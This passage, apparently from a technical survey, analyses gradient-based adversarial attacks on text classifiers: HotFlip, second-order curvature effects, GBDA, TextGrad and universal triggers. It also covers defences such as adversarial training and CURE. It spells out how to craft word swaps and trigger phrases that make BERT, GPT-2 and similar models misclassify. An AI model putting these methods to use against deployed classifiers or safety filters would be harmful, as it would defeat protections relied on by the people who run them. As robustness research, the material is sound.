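HotFlip also beat a black-box attack that tried random character changes. This shows that the gradient is better than guessing, but not how accurate its estimates are. A comparison with an attack that measured the true loss of every flip would have shown how often HotFlip's first choice was the best flip.

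The misspellings had little effect on how accurately people labeled the text. Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowdworkers to label 600 stories by topic, half of them altered to fool the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49 percent on the originals and 85.71 percent on the altered stories. Topic labeling is a coarse test of whether the stories kept their meaning, but these edits seem to produce few second-order examples in the constraint sense.

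The classifier is so sensitive partly because it produces an embedding for any string of characters. Where a model with a fixed vocabulary might treat "loral" as an unknown word, this model gives it a vector whose nearest neighbours include "moral" and "coral", but not "local". The vector for "taln" is near those for "tall" and "tale" instead of "talk", so one wrong letter can have the same effect as replacing the whole word.

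HotFlip is fast enough that Ebrahimi and colleagues could generate new examples throughout training. They compared this method with training on random character changes and with training on noise added to the embeddings in the direction of the gradient, which produces no real text.

| Training | Error on unaltered stories | HotFlip's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With gradient-based noise in the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
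| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's examples reduced the attack's success rate the most, to 69 percent, and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered stories. But that rate is still high, and the experiment tested only flips, the one operation used in training. The training attack was also weaker than the test attack, which used beam search. To save time, the training attack computed the gradient once and made all its best flips together, changing 20 percent of the characters.

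### Only 41 film reviews

When HotFlip replaces whole words, it needs constraints for the same reason TextFooler does. Ebrahimi and colleagues required the old and new words to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and they ruled out stop words and other forms of the same word. Under these constraints, they found only 41 successful examples with one or two flips against a CNN trained on SST (the film-review phrases from earlier), or 2 percent of the sentences the CNN had classified correctly.

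Several examples add praise to a negative review. One review says that "enigma" is a "good" name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable", and changing "good" to "terrific" flipped the prediction. The review is still hostile, so this is a real error by the classifier. Other swaps are less convincing, such as replacing "exudes" with "infuses" in "culkin exudes none of the charm".

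Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that such examples are too rare to be much of a threat to word-level models. But the 2 percent depends heavily on the constraints, as TextFooler's success rate did when Morris and colleagues tightened its checks. Strict constraints also remove the main reason for using the gradient. If only five acceptable synonyms remain for each of 20 words, the attacker can try all 100 substitutions and measure the loss exactly. The gradient saves far more work when there are many candidates, as when the attacker can use any character or is searching for a trigger, a short phrase that need not mean anything.

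### What the slope leaves out

Ranking the candidates by slope can put them in the wrong order, even when the list is long. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not analyse this error. The following calculation applies ordinary calculus to their flips, using invented numbers.

For a change v to the embeddings, the loss near x is approximately

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + g·v + ½vᵀHv

where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. HotFlip uses g·v. The last term measures how much the slope changes along the way. It is negative if the loss bends downward in the direction of v and positive if it bends upward.

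Suppose there are two candidate replacements for a word at (1, 1), where the gradient is (0.5, −1). The Hessian is diagonal with entries 0 and −1, so the loss curves downward along the second coordinate and doesn't curve along the first.

| Candidate | Change v | HotFlip's estimate g·v | Curvature term ½vᵀHv | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at (2, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 1.0 | −0.125 | 0.875 |
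| B, at (0, −1) | (−1, −2) | 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

HotFlip would choose B, which actually lowers the loss and makes the model more confident in the right answer. A would have raised the loss by 0.875.

The loss rises at first in the direction of B. Moving a fraction t of the way changes the loss by 1.5t − 2t², which is highest at t = 0.375, where the loss has risen by about 0.28. An attacker could stop there with an image, but a text attacker has to go all the way to a real word, at t = 1, where the loss is 0.5 lower than at the start.

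Doubling the length of a jump doubles the slope term but quadruples the curvature term. Unconstrained HotFlip therefore favours distant words, for which its estimates are least reliable. Limiting the attack to nearby words preserves more of the meaning and usually improves the estimate.

### Two flips that cancel

Curvature also determines how flips affect each other. If the attack makes two flips v₁ and v₂, the full second-order estimate of the change in loss is

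g·v₁ + g·v₂ + v₂ᵀHv₁ + ½v₁ᵀHv₁ + ½v₂ᵀHv₂

The third term is the interaction between the flips, and the last two are the flips' own curvature.

In the positive review "a good film", replacing "good" with "bad" might raise the loss by an estimated 1.0, and replacing "a" with "no" might raise it by 0.8. Doing both gives "no bad film", which is more favourable than either change alone would suggest. If the interaction is −1.5, the second flip changes the loss by −0.7 instead of 0.8. The attack used in HotFlip's adversarial training ignores the interaction because it picks all its flips from one gradient, which may partly explain why its examples did not prepare the model better for the beam search.

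The beam search does account for the interaction, because it computes a new gradient after the first flip. At x + v₁ the gradient is approximately g + Hv₁, so the estimated gain of the second flip is

(g + Hv₁)·v₂ = g·v₂ + v₂ᵀHv₁

Adding the gains of the two flips gives the first three terms of the full estimate. The missing terms are ½v₁ᵀHv₁ and ½v₂ᵀHv₂, because each flip's gain is calculated from the slope at the start of the jump.

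The error can accumulate. If the attack moves to word B in the table above and then back to the original word, the first flip scores 1.5. At B the gradient is (0.5, 1), so the flip back, (1, 2), scores 2.5. The total is 4.0, although the text and its loss are the same as at the start. Ebrahimi and colleagues score a sequence of flips with this kind of sum. Computing each new gradient requires a forward pass, which also gives the true loss, so an attacker could replace the accumulated estimates with the true loss without extra computation. The score would then omit curvature only for the latest flip.

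### Checking a shortlist

Measuring the true loss for the most promising candidates also corrects HotFlip's error in estimating the effect of the latest flip. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) uses HotFlip's estimate to select the 50 best tokens at each position, then runs the model on each and keeps the best one. For a sentence of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000, this takes about 1,000 runs per change, instead of the 600,000 needed to try every token at every position.

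In the example above, both A and B would make the shortlist, and running the model would show that B lowers the loss. This check uses the actual altered text, so it includes the curvature and every higher-order effect.

The paper describes a shortlist of at least 10 candidates as critical to strong results, which suggests that the token with the best estimate is often not the best token. This doesn't prove that curvature is the cause, since the loss may not be close to quadratic over a long jump.

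An attack that tests only a shortlist of words ranked by slope can miss the word that would raise the loss most. Suppose the loss curves strongly upward toward a third candidate, with a slope term of 0.1 and a curvature term of 2. This candidate would raise the loss by 2.1, more than any other, but it might rank thousands of places too low for the attack to test it.

### Evidence from images

For image classifiers, researchers have measured the curvature of the loss and its effect on attacks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, examined networks trained on CIFAR-10, the small colour photographs mentioned earlier. Each image has 3,072 numbers, so the full Hessian would have more than 9 million entries. They avoided computing it by using the difference between two gradients:

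Hz ≈ [∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)] / h

This gives the product of H with any direction z. It can also be more informative than the exact Hessian. Many networks consist of flat pieces joined at creases, so the second derivatives of their class scores are exactly zero within each piece. With a reasonably large h, the two gradients come from different pieces, and their difference shows how the surface bends overall.

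They then trained the network further on adversarial examples, which greatly reduced the curvature. The table shows the network's accuracy before and after this training, under attacks that could change each pixel by at most 4 of the 256 brightness levels.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 1 step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
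| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, one long step along the initial slope missed many errors that 20 shorter steps found. Afterwards, one step was almost as good as 20. This fits the idea that curvature makes a single long step, such as a HotFlip swap, unreliable. However, these results come from images and don't measure how curved a text classifier's loss is between two words.

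Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive how curvature affects the distance to an error. Let c be the rise in loss needed to change the prediction, let ‖g‖ be the length of the gradient, and let ν be the greatest upward curvature in any direction. If the loss is quadratic, the smallest perturbation that works has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With c = ‖g‖ = 1, the bound is close to 1 when the curvature is tiny, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.33 when ν = 12. Upward curvature lets the attacker reach the boundary sooner. The bound is exact when the gradient points along the most curved direction. The average alignment between these two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after, where 1 is perfect alignment and two random directions would score about 0.02.

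This argument is compatible with that of Goodfellow and colleagues, although they blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear. They explain how many small changes add up to a large slope term, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues hold the slope fixed and ask what happens when the curvature grows. A network with a steep slope and high curvature would be vulnerable for both reasons.

### Image attacks that use the Hessian

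Adversarial training can leave the loss almost flat around an image, so the gradient is little help to an attacker. If the gradient is zero, a perturbation r changes the loss by ½rᵀHr to second order, where H is the Hessian, and the most damaging perturbation of a given length points along the direction of greatest upward curvature. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2019) bases an attack on this. The attack avoids computing H by adding a small random perturbation d to the image x and taking the gradient there. If the gradient at x is zero, the gradient at x + d is roughly Hd, which tends to point toward the most curved directions.

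One random d gives a noisy answer, so the attack averages the gradients over many of them, but this undermines the second-order argument. The noise is symmetric, so d and −d are equally likely, and their contributions Hd and −Hd cancel. This leaves the gradient of the loss averaged over the neighbourhood of the image. Following that gradient can still lead out of a flat patch, which may be why the attack works, but it is closer to a first-order attack on a smoother loss. *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2019), by the same researchers, describes the technique as averaging gradients over randomly perturbed images. The technique has a separate justification there, because the defence they attack adds random noise to each image before classifying it.

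On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Li and colleagues used perturbations of limited total length to attack models trained to resist perturbations with a limit on each pixel. Projected gradient descent left one of these models with 92.8 percent accuracy, and the new attack reduced it to zero. The perturbations are large, equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. At half that length, the new attack left an adversarially trained model with 41 percent accuracy.

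The advantage largely disappeared when the training had used the same kind of limit as the attack. It also disappeared against models trained on examples made against several networks, where accuracy was 65.3 percent under projected gradient descent and 65.8 percent under the new attack. Li and colleagues did not see similar results on CIFAR-10. They suggest that adversarial training rarely flattens the loss so completely for more complex images, which would limit the attack to models with an unusual weakness.

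Qian and colleagues use the Hessian in nearly the opposite way. They move the image in the direction H⁻¹g, the gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Hessian, which they approximate from a limited number of Hessian-vector products. Multiplying by the inverse gives the least weight to the directions with the greatest curvature. But if the curvature is positive, an attacker moving a fixed distance increases a quadratic loss most by giving more weight to those directions.

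Their derivation also has a sign problem. They set the slope of the quadratic estimate to zero to find its highest point, which gives −H⁻¹g, but the attack uses H⁻¹g. If the gradient is 1 and the curvature is 2, the slope is zero at −0.5, which is a minimum, and the attack moves to 0.5. This move goes uphill, but not to the point the derivation describes. Where the curvature is negative, H⁻¹g points downhill. The attack may still be strong in practice, as Qian and colleagues report, but this derivation doesn't explain why.

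Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability*, directly maximise the quadratic estimate within the allowed distance. They start in the direction of the gradient. At each step they compute the slope of the quadratic estimate, find the allowed perturbation that would increase the estimate most if that slope were constant, and move a fraction of the way toward it. The fraction for each step is fixed in advance, so there is no step size to tune.

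The attack works only as well as a quadratic describes the loss. If the attacker solves the quadratic problem exactly, the loss reached within a distance ε is at most ε³M/3 below the maximum, where M bounds the third derivatives. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts print a bound with extra terms for the slope and the curvature, but these are unnecessary because the quadratic estimate already includes both. They argue that the attack should be about as strong as projected gradient descent against robust models, whose losses are smoother, and weaker against ordinary models, and they report that their experiments agree. This is discouraging for adding a curvature term to HotFlip, because a quadratic may poorly describe ordinary models, which have the most curvature to correct for.

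### Training for lower curvature

If curvature makes networks vulnerable, reducing it should help. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

‖∇J(x + hz) − ∇J(x)‖²

The penalty is high when the gradient changes quickly along z, the direction of the fast gradient sign method. The method, called CURE, was applied to an ordinary network for 20 passes through the training data. The accuracies under attack in this table are for 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a limit of 8 brightness levels.

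| Network and images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, unaltered | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Smaller network, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Larger network, unaltered | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Larger network, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE does not train on adversarial examples, so its results are good evidence that lower curvature accounts for much of the benefit of adversarial training. It doesn't account for all of the benefit, since adversarial training is still ahead by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. A network can appear robust because its gradients have become useless to attackers. To check for this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked the larger network with up to 100 steps and with a method that uses no gradients. Its accuracy was 41.1 percent under the first attack and 44.5 percent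 under the second, so neither revealed a hidden weakness.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts turn their quadratic attack into a defence by penalising the rise in loss that it causes. Trained with one step of the attack per example, their network kept 66.0 percent accuracy against 100 steps of projected gradient descent, compared with 62.8 percent for a network adversarially trained with three steps. Their method usually did slightly worse than full adversarial training with ten steps.

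Such results depend on which attacks are used in the tests. Qian and colleagues note that SOAR, another defence based on a second-order approximation, did well against standard attacks but was vulnerable to AutoAttack, a combination of four stronger ones. A guarantee would avoid this problem. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates a limit on the curvature of a whole network from limits on its layers. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the limit for the network is the sum of the limits for the layers. Training can then lower this limit. The limit holds for every input, whereas CURE's penalty measures curvature only near the training images. *S-GBT* applies a similar idea to text by bounding second derivatives.

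### Would second derivatives help an attack on text?

Most attacks on text use only zeroth- or first-order information. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) describes earlier attacks as mostly black-box with "zeroth-order strategies", and HotFlip-style white-box attacks are first-order. Literature searches have so far found no text attack that computes second derivatives, although one may exist.

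The extra computation is a plausible reason to leave out the curvature term. To find that term for one candidate, the attacker needs Hv, which takes another gradient at a nearby point, and therefore a forward and a backward pass. Running the model on the altered text takes only the forward pass and gives the exact loss, so an attacker with a shortlist of 50 words would learn more with less computation by testing each word directly.

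Second-order terms might be worth using to compile the shortlist. If embeddings have 300 numbers, the curvature at one position in the sentence is a 300 by 300 matrix, which the attacker can estimate from about 300 extra gradients. The attacker can then rank all 30,000 words by slope and curvature together using simple arithmetic, whereas testing them all would take 30,000 runs of the model. The better ranking could find words that HotFlip misses because the loss curves strongly upward in their direction. But it would help only if a quadratic is still reasonably accurate at the distance of a real word, which the attacker could check by comparing its predictions with the true loss on a few hundred swaps.

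## GBDA and TextGrad, which optimise over mixtures of words

HotFlip uses the gradient at one real word to jump straight to another. An attacker can instead take many small steps through the continuous embedding space and choose actual words only at the end. The difficulty is turning the point that fools the classifier into a word.

### Noise in the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, never return to words at all. While training an LSTM, they shift the embeddings of each text in the direction that raises the loss fastest, and train the network to give the right answer anyway. The shift is

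r = ε·g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to all the embeddings in the text, ‖g‖ is its length and ε is the length of the shift. If the text were just "film", at (0.20, 0.70), with a gradient of (3, −2) and ε = 0.1, the shift would be about (0.08, −0.06) and the new point (0.28, 0.64).

The shift follows the gradient, although people often describe it as adding noise. An average IMDB review has 239 words, or about 61,000 numbers at 256 per word. In a space that large, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.004 with the gradient, so random noise of the same length raises the loss only about 1/250 as much, to a first approximation. The difference shows in the LSTM's error rates on IMDB, which were 7.39 percent without any shift, 7.20 percent with random noise and 6.21 percent with shifts along the gradient. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding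 Space for Text* (2018) re-implemented the gradient method and got 6.12 percent.

Another version, virtual adversarial training, uses curvature. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. This doesn't require the correct label, so the method can also learn from unlabelled reviews. With no shift, the change is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero. Miyato and colleagues therefore take the gradient at a small random shift d, as Li and colleagues' attack on images does. If the Hessian has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, d = (0.1, 0.1) gives a gradient of (0.4, 0.1), which points more toward the direction of higher curvature. Each text gets only one d, so contributions from different shifts don't cancel as they do in that attack. Virtual adversarial training reduced the error on IMDB to 5.91 percent but raised it from 17.9 to 19.1 percent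 on the much shorter Rotten Tomatoes snippets.

Virtual adversarial training is thus a second-order method for text in the sense that it uses curvature, but it produces no altered text. The point (0.28, 0.64) does not correspond to any word, so an attacker who can submit only text cannot enter it. Miyato and colleagues give these reasons for not presenting their training method as a defence.

The shifts show how stable a model's answer is around a given text, and training on them improves the embeddings. With ordinary training, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", but after training on gradient shifts it was the nineteenth. This training needed only the sentiment labels to separate the two words, whereas counter-fitting uses a list of antonyms.

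### Drawing a word by degrees

GBDA, the gradient-based distributional attack, comes from *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. Instead of a single altered text, it optimises a table of scores, Θ, with one score for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For a 20-token review and a vocabulary of 30,000, that is 600,000 scores. At each position, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The model can process such a mixture as a weighted average of embeddings:

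e(π) = Σⱼ πⱼ e(j)

Half "film" and half "movie" gives (0.25, 0.65).

The attacker needs real texts drawn from these probabilities to fool the model. But a draw picks one word outright, and backpropagation cannot pass through such a choice. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, get around this by first rewriting the draw as a contest. For each word, take a random number u between 0 and 1 and compute the noise g = −log(−log u). Add the noise to the logarithm of the word's probability, and pick the word with the highest total. This picks every word with exactly the right probability. They then replace "pick the highest" with a softmax, which has a gradient:

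π̃ⱼ = exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp((log πₖ + gₖ)/T)

T is the temperature. GBDA uses its scores Θ in place of log π, which gives the same result because the two differ only by a constant at each position.

Suppose the candidates at one position are "film", "movie" and "turnip", and the random numbers are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Word | Probability | Noise g | log π + g | Share at T = 1 | Share at T = 0.1 |
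|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 0.5 | 0.09 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| movie | 0.3 | 1.03 | −0.17 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| turnip | 0.2 | −0.48 | −2.09 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

"Movie" has the largest weight at either temperature. At T = 1 the model receives a blend at about (0.31, 0.55), and at T = 0.1 it receives almost exactly the embedding of "movie".

A low temperature makes the mixtures resemble real words, but Jang and colleagues warn that it also makes the gradients erratic. A word's share π̃ changes with its own score at a rate of π̃(1 − π̃)/T. When two words have equal scores, this rate is 0.25 at T = 1 and 2.5 at T = 0.1. When one word's score is 2 higher, the rate is about 0.1 at T = 1 and practically zero at T = 0.1. At low temperatures, most draws therefore provide almost no gradient and a few provide a very large one. To address this, they usually start with a high temperature and lower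 it gradually.

The same problem arises at the start of an attack, when the original word holds nearly all the weight. GBDA gives each original token a score of 12 or 15 and every other token zero. With a vocabulary of 30,000, the original token then has a probability of 84 or 99 percent. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari use similar mixtures without the noise, to calculate how text vectors respond to changes in wording rather than to generate attacks. They find that the derivatives of the softmax almost vanish when one word holds nearly all the weight, and that their linear approximation breaks down for changes far smaller than any genuine paraphrase. In GBDA, the noise sometimes gives another word much more weight, which should help the attack move away from the original text.

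### GBDA's loss and its results

GBDA minimises a sum of three terms:

margin + λ₁ × (improbability of the text) + λ₂ × (1 − BERTScore)

The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label, plus a constant κ, with negative values set to zero. With κ = 3, the attack keeps lowering the margin until a wrong label leads by 3, which leaves some room for the difference between a mixture and the words drawn from it. A language model measures how improbable the altered text is, and BERTScore compares that text with the original. The attack takes 100 steps, averaging over 10 noisy mixtures at each. It then draws up to 100 real texts and stops at the first one the target model gets wrong.

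The targets were BERT, GPT-2 and XLM, a model trained on both English and German. The cells for each model give its percentage accuracy on 1,000 test inputs before and after the attack. The last column gives the average similarity, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, between the original texts and those GBDA produced against BERT.

| Dataset and task | GPT-2 | XLM | BERT | Similarity |
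|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia, topic of encyclopaedia articles | 99.2 → 5.2 | 99.1 → 7.6 | 99.2 → 7.1 | 0.80 |
| AG's News, topic | 94.8 → 6.6 | 94.4 → 5.4 | 95.1 → 3.5 | 0.80 |
| Yelp, sentiment | 97.8 → 2.9 | 96.3 → 3.4 | 97.3 → 4.4 | 0.94 |
| IMDB, sentiment | 93.8 → 7.6 | 87.6 → 0.1 | 93.0 → 1.8 | 0.96 |
| MultiNLI (matched), altered hypothesis | 81.7 → 2.8 | 76.9 → 5.4 | 84.6 → 5.5 | 0.82 |

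In the published version, BERT's accuracy on AG's News falls from 95.1 to 3.5 percent under attack. The text of an earlier preprint gives a fall from 94.2 to 2.5 percent, though the preprint's table starts from 95.1.

The similarity scores are less reassuring than they look, because the encoder also gave 0.93 to "Two women are standing down". In one printed entailment example, the premise says that pesticide concentrations should not exceed certain official values where these are available. The hypothesis "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water" contradicts it. GBDA replaced "no" with "varying", and the model switched to entailment. That answer is reasonable for the new hypothesis, so this is probably a second-order example in the constraint sense. In a news story, GBDA changed the "European Commission" to the "eurozone Union" and its accession talks with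 Turkey to talks with Barcelona. The model switched from World to Business, which looks like an error, but the story no longer reports the same event.

According to the published abstract, GBDA's changes were as hard to notice as those of earlier attacks, in both automatic and human evaluation. This doesn't show how often the correct label changed, because a change such as replacing "no" with "varying" is easy to overlook but can change the correct label.

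### What a mixture loses when it becomes a word

In the earlier example of curvature, the loss peaks 37.5 percent of the way from the original word to word B, at 0.28 above its starting value. An optimiser working over mixtures can stop there, but choosing either word loses that increase, because the original word leaves the loss unchanged and B lowers it by 0.5.

Optimising the mixture directly would therefore end at a point that has no suitable word to round to. The mixture raises the loss, but drawing words with the same weights would lower it by 0.375 × 0.5, or about 0.19, on average. Gumbel-softmax reduces this mismatch at low temperatures, because the model then mostly receives inputs close to real words, which steers the optimisation away from B.

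GBDA draws each token independently, so it can also combine words that don't suit each other. Suppose it gives "very" and "not" equal weight at one position, and "good" and "bad" equal weight at the next. "Very good" and "not bad" would both suit a positive review, but half of the draws will be "very bad" or "not good".

A smaller loss occurs when the tokens are converted to a string. GBDA might choose the pieces "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the target's tokeniser would split that word into "juic" and "y". This affects about 2 percent of tokens, and the reported accuracies already include this effect.

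Rounding matters little for projected gradient descent on images. Saving the altered image rounds each colour value to one of 256 levels, which moves it by at most half a level, while a typical attack may change it by 8 levels. In text, rounding a mixture of words to a single word can cause a change as large as the attack itself made.

### TextGrad

Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *TextGrad*, set out to build a counterpart of projected gradient descent for text. They first cut down the vocabulary. A language model such as BERT proposes around 50 replacements for each token, and the attack discards antonyms listed in WordNet, stop words, word fragments and words that are not nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Two sets of variables then describe an attack:

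- zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes position i and 0 if it does not
- uᵢⱼ is 1 if candidate j is the replacement at position i and 0 otherwise

The sum of the z's must not exceed a budget, which in the main experiments is 25 percent of the number of words. TextGrad chooses positions and replacements together, whereas TextFooler ranks the positions before it looks for replacements, so it can pass over a position that seems unimportant but has a very damaging replacement.

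The convex relaxation lets every z and u take any value between 0 and 1, with the u's at each position adding up to 1. TextGrad treats these values as probabilities and repeats the following steps 20 times:

1. Draw 20 real texts from the current probabilities.
2. Run the target model on each, and compute the gradient there with respect to z and u, as if the draw had not happened.
3. Average the gradients and move z and u a step in the direction that lowers the attack's loss.
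4. Project the result back onto valid probabilities and the budget.

If a step leaves the weights for three candidates at (0.9, 0.4, −0.1), the projection subtracts 0.15 from each and sets negative results to zero. This gives (0.75, 0.25, 0), which sums to 1.

TextGrad's loss combines a margin like GBDA's, without the extra lead κ, and a penalty for replacements to which the language model assigns low probability. After the last step, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps the successful one with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. If none succeeds, it starts again from a different point, up to 10 times.

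| | Projected gradient descent on images | GBDA | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack adjusts | Pixel values | Scores for every token at every position | Weights for positions and about 50 candidates each |
| Where it takes the gradient | At the altered image | At noisy mixtures | At real texts |
| What limits the change | Projection to within ε | Penalties in the loss | Projection onto a budget |
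| How it returns to a valid input | Rounds colour values | Draws up to 100 texts | Draws 20 texts, with restarts |

TextGrad therefore never needs the target to evaluate a mixture. Like HotFlip's, its gradient is a slope at a real word and does not account for curvature, but averaging over 20 texts makes it depend less on any one of them. TextGrad took 3.7 seconds per text on SST-2, compared with 11.4 for GBDA and 1.0 for TextFooler.

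### How much the gradient adds

Hou and colleagues compared TextGrad with seven other attacks. One was a greedy search through the same candidate words, so comparing it with TextGrad separates the effect of the optimisation from that of the word list. The table gives success rates against BERT, in percent. RTE and QNLI are two more entailment-style datasets, and the last two columns are for versions of TextGrad with parts removed.

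| Dataset | TextFooler | HotFlip | GBDA | Greedy search | TextGrad | No restarts | No restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 82.8 | 56.1 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 90.3 | 78.3 |
| MultiNLI | 74.8 | 54.4 | 93.4 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 85.4 |
| RTE | 59.6 | 45.5 | 68.2 | 60.7 | 71.9 | 67.4 | 59.0 |
| QNLI | 53.6 | 48.1 | 63.5 | 68.0 | 70.5 | 65.3 | 55.1 |
| AG's News | 59.4 | 49.3 | 70.3 | 60.4 | 74.5 | 68.9 | 54.2 |

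TextGrad beats the greedy search, which tries candidates one by one, by 2.5 to 14 points on every dataset. When allowed to change only 5 percent of the words on SST-2, it succeeds on 31.6 percent of texts, compared with 20.1 percent for the next best attack. But part of its lead comes from restarts, and without them it falls behind the greedy search on QNLI. Without restarts or sampling, it does worse than the greedy search on all five datasets. This is the best evidence in either paper that the success of such attacks depends on how they turn mixtures of words back into discrete text.

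On AG's News, GBDA reduced accuracy from 95.1 to 3.5 percent, a success rate of about 96 percent, compared with the 70 percent reported by Hou and colleagues. The BERT models may differ, but so does the weight on similarity. Hou and colleagues set it to 200 on this dataset, the highest value in the GBDA paper's range, because lower values produced very poor text. GBDA's success rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the similarity weight used.

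Hou and colleagues' most important result, reported in an appendix, is a human evaluation of 100 SST-2 texts that both TextGrad and BAE-R, a version of BAE, had attacked successfully. Four people labelled the altered texts as positive or negative without seeing the original labels. Their labels agreed with the original ones for only 43.5 percent of TextGrad's examples and 39.75 percent of BAE-R's. Since there were only two possible labels, people usually read the altered review as having the opposite sentiment, and in those cases the classifier was right to change its prediction. The paper nevertheless presents the result as a slight advantage for TextGrad. If people agreed with the original label equally often across all of TextGrad's successes on SST-2, counting only the successes where they agreed would lower its success rate from 93.5 to about 41 percent.

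### Training on TextGrad's examples

Because TextGrad is fairly fast, Hou and colleagues could also use it to generate new adversarial examples during training. The table shows BERT's accuracy on SST-2, in percent. PGD-AT and FreeLB perturb the embeddings, as Miyato and colleagues did, while the methods in the last two rows alter the text itself.

| Training | Unaltered | Under TextGrad | Under TextFooler | Under BAE-R |
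|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| PGD-AT | 92.3 | 10.2 | 23.7 | 15.5 |
| FreeLB | 93.5 | 7.3 | 26.2 | 18.8 |
| TextFooler's examples | 88.2 | 16.0 | 49.7 | 19.8 |
| TextGrad's examples | 80.4 | 50.6 | 33.9 | 41.1 |

Shifting the embeddings barely protects against attacks that use real words, which supports Miyato and colleagues' caution. Training on TextGrad's examples helps much more, even against attacks not used in training, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered text by nearly 13 points.

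The human check may explain that drawback. If most of the altered reviews have changed sentiment, training the model on them with their original labels teaches it wrong answers. The changed sentiment would also inflate the robustness figures, because a model that still predicts "positive" for a review that has become negative counts as having resisted the attack. Some of the gain may be real, but the table can't show how much.

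### A similarity model inside the loss

TextFooler uses its similarity model to filter a short list of supposed synonyms. GBDA includes BERTScore in the loss and can choose any token in the vocabulary, so it can follow the gradient towards tokens that change the prediction while keeping the score high. In effect, it is a white-box attack on both the similarity model and the target. BERTScore was already the weaker constraint in most of Morris's tests, which did not use its gradient.

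The loss also lets the attack give up similarity to improve the margin. With a weight of 20, lowering BERTScore by 0.1 adds 2 to the loss, so the total still falls if the margin improves by more than 2 (leaving fluency aside). A higher weight raises the improvement required but doesn't rule this out. The score also applies to mixtures of words, so a blend of 60 percent "deep" and 40 percent "shallow" might score well and still produce "shallow" in two draws out of five.

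GBDA's last step raises the share of invalid texts, because it checks only whether a drawn text flips the target's prediction. Suppose 5 percent of draws change the correct label and always flip the prediction, and 5 percent of the other draws also flip it. Then about half of the texts GBDA accepts are invalid, although only 5 percent of all draws were. The GBDA paper notes that one could filter the draws at this stage, but its experiments did not.

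The papers offer only indirect evidence on how often this happens. The preprint shows that a lower weight on similarity produces more aggressive changes, which fool other models more easily. In the published results, GBDA's average similarity under the Universal Sentence Encoder is at least 0.80 in white-box attacks, but falls as low as 0.69 when texts optimised against GPT-2 are used on BERT. The encoder is a useful check because it is not in the loss, but an average can hide many individual failures. The pesticide example shows that the meaning does change in at least some cases.

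Leaving out the similarity model doesn't solve the problem either. TextGrad's loss has terms for fluency and wrong predictions but none for meaning, and fewer than half of its examples in the human check kept their label. A fluency term would not rule out a phrase like "a deep and meaningless film", which is fluent despite the change in meaning. A fairer test of GBDA's design would run the attack at several similarity weights, including zero, and have people label the results.

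White-box attacks of this kind remain a small part of the literature on text classifiers. *PivotAttack* (2026) still names HotFlip, GBDA and TextGrad as its examples of gradient-based attacks.

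## Universal triggers, one phrase for many inputs

GBDA and TextGrad repeat their search for every text they attack. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that searches once for a short phrase, called a universal trigger, that makes the target model err on most texts of a given class. For example, one sentiment classifier labels most positive film reviews negative when "zoning tapping fiennes" comes before them. Finding the phrase requires access to the model's gradients, but afterwards anyone can paste it into a review.

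### Averaging the gradient

The attacker first chooses a length for the trigger and a target label, say three words and "negative". The attack puts "the the the" in front of a batch of positive reviews, then looks for the trigger t that minimises

average over reviews x of L(negative, f(t; x))

where f(t; x) is the model's output for review x with the trigger in front, and L is the loss for the label the attacker wants.

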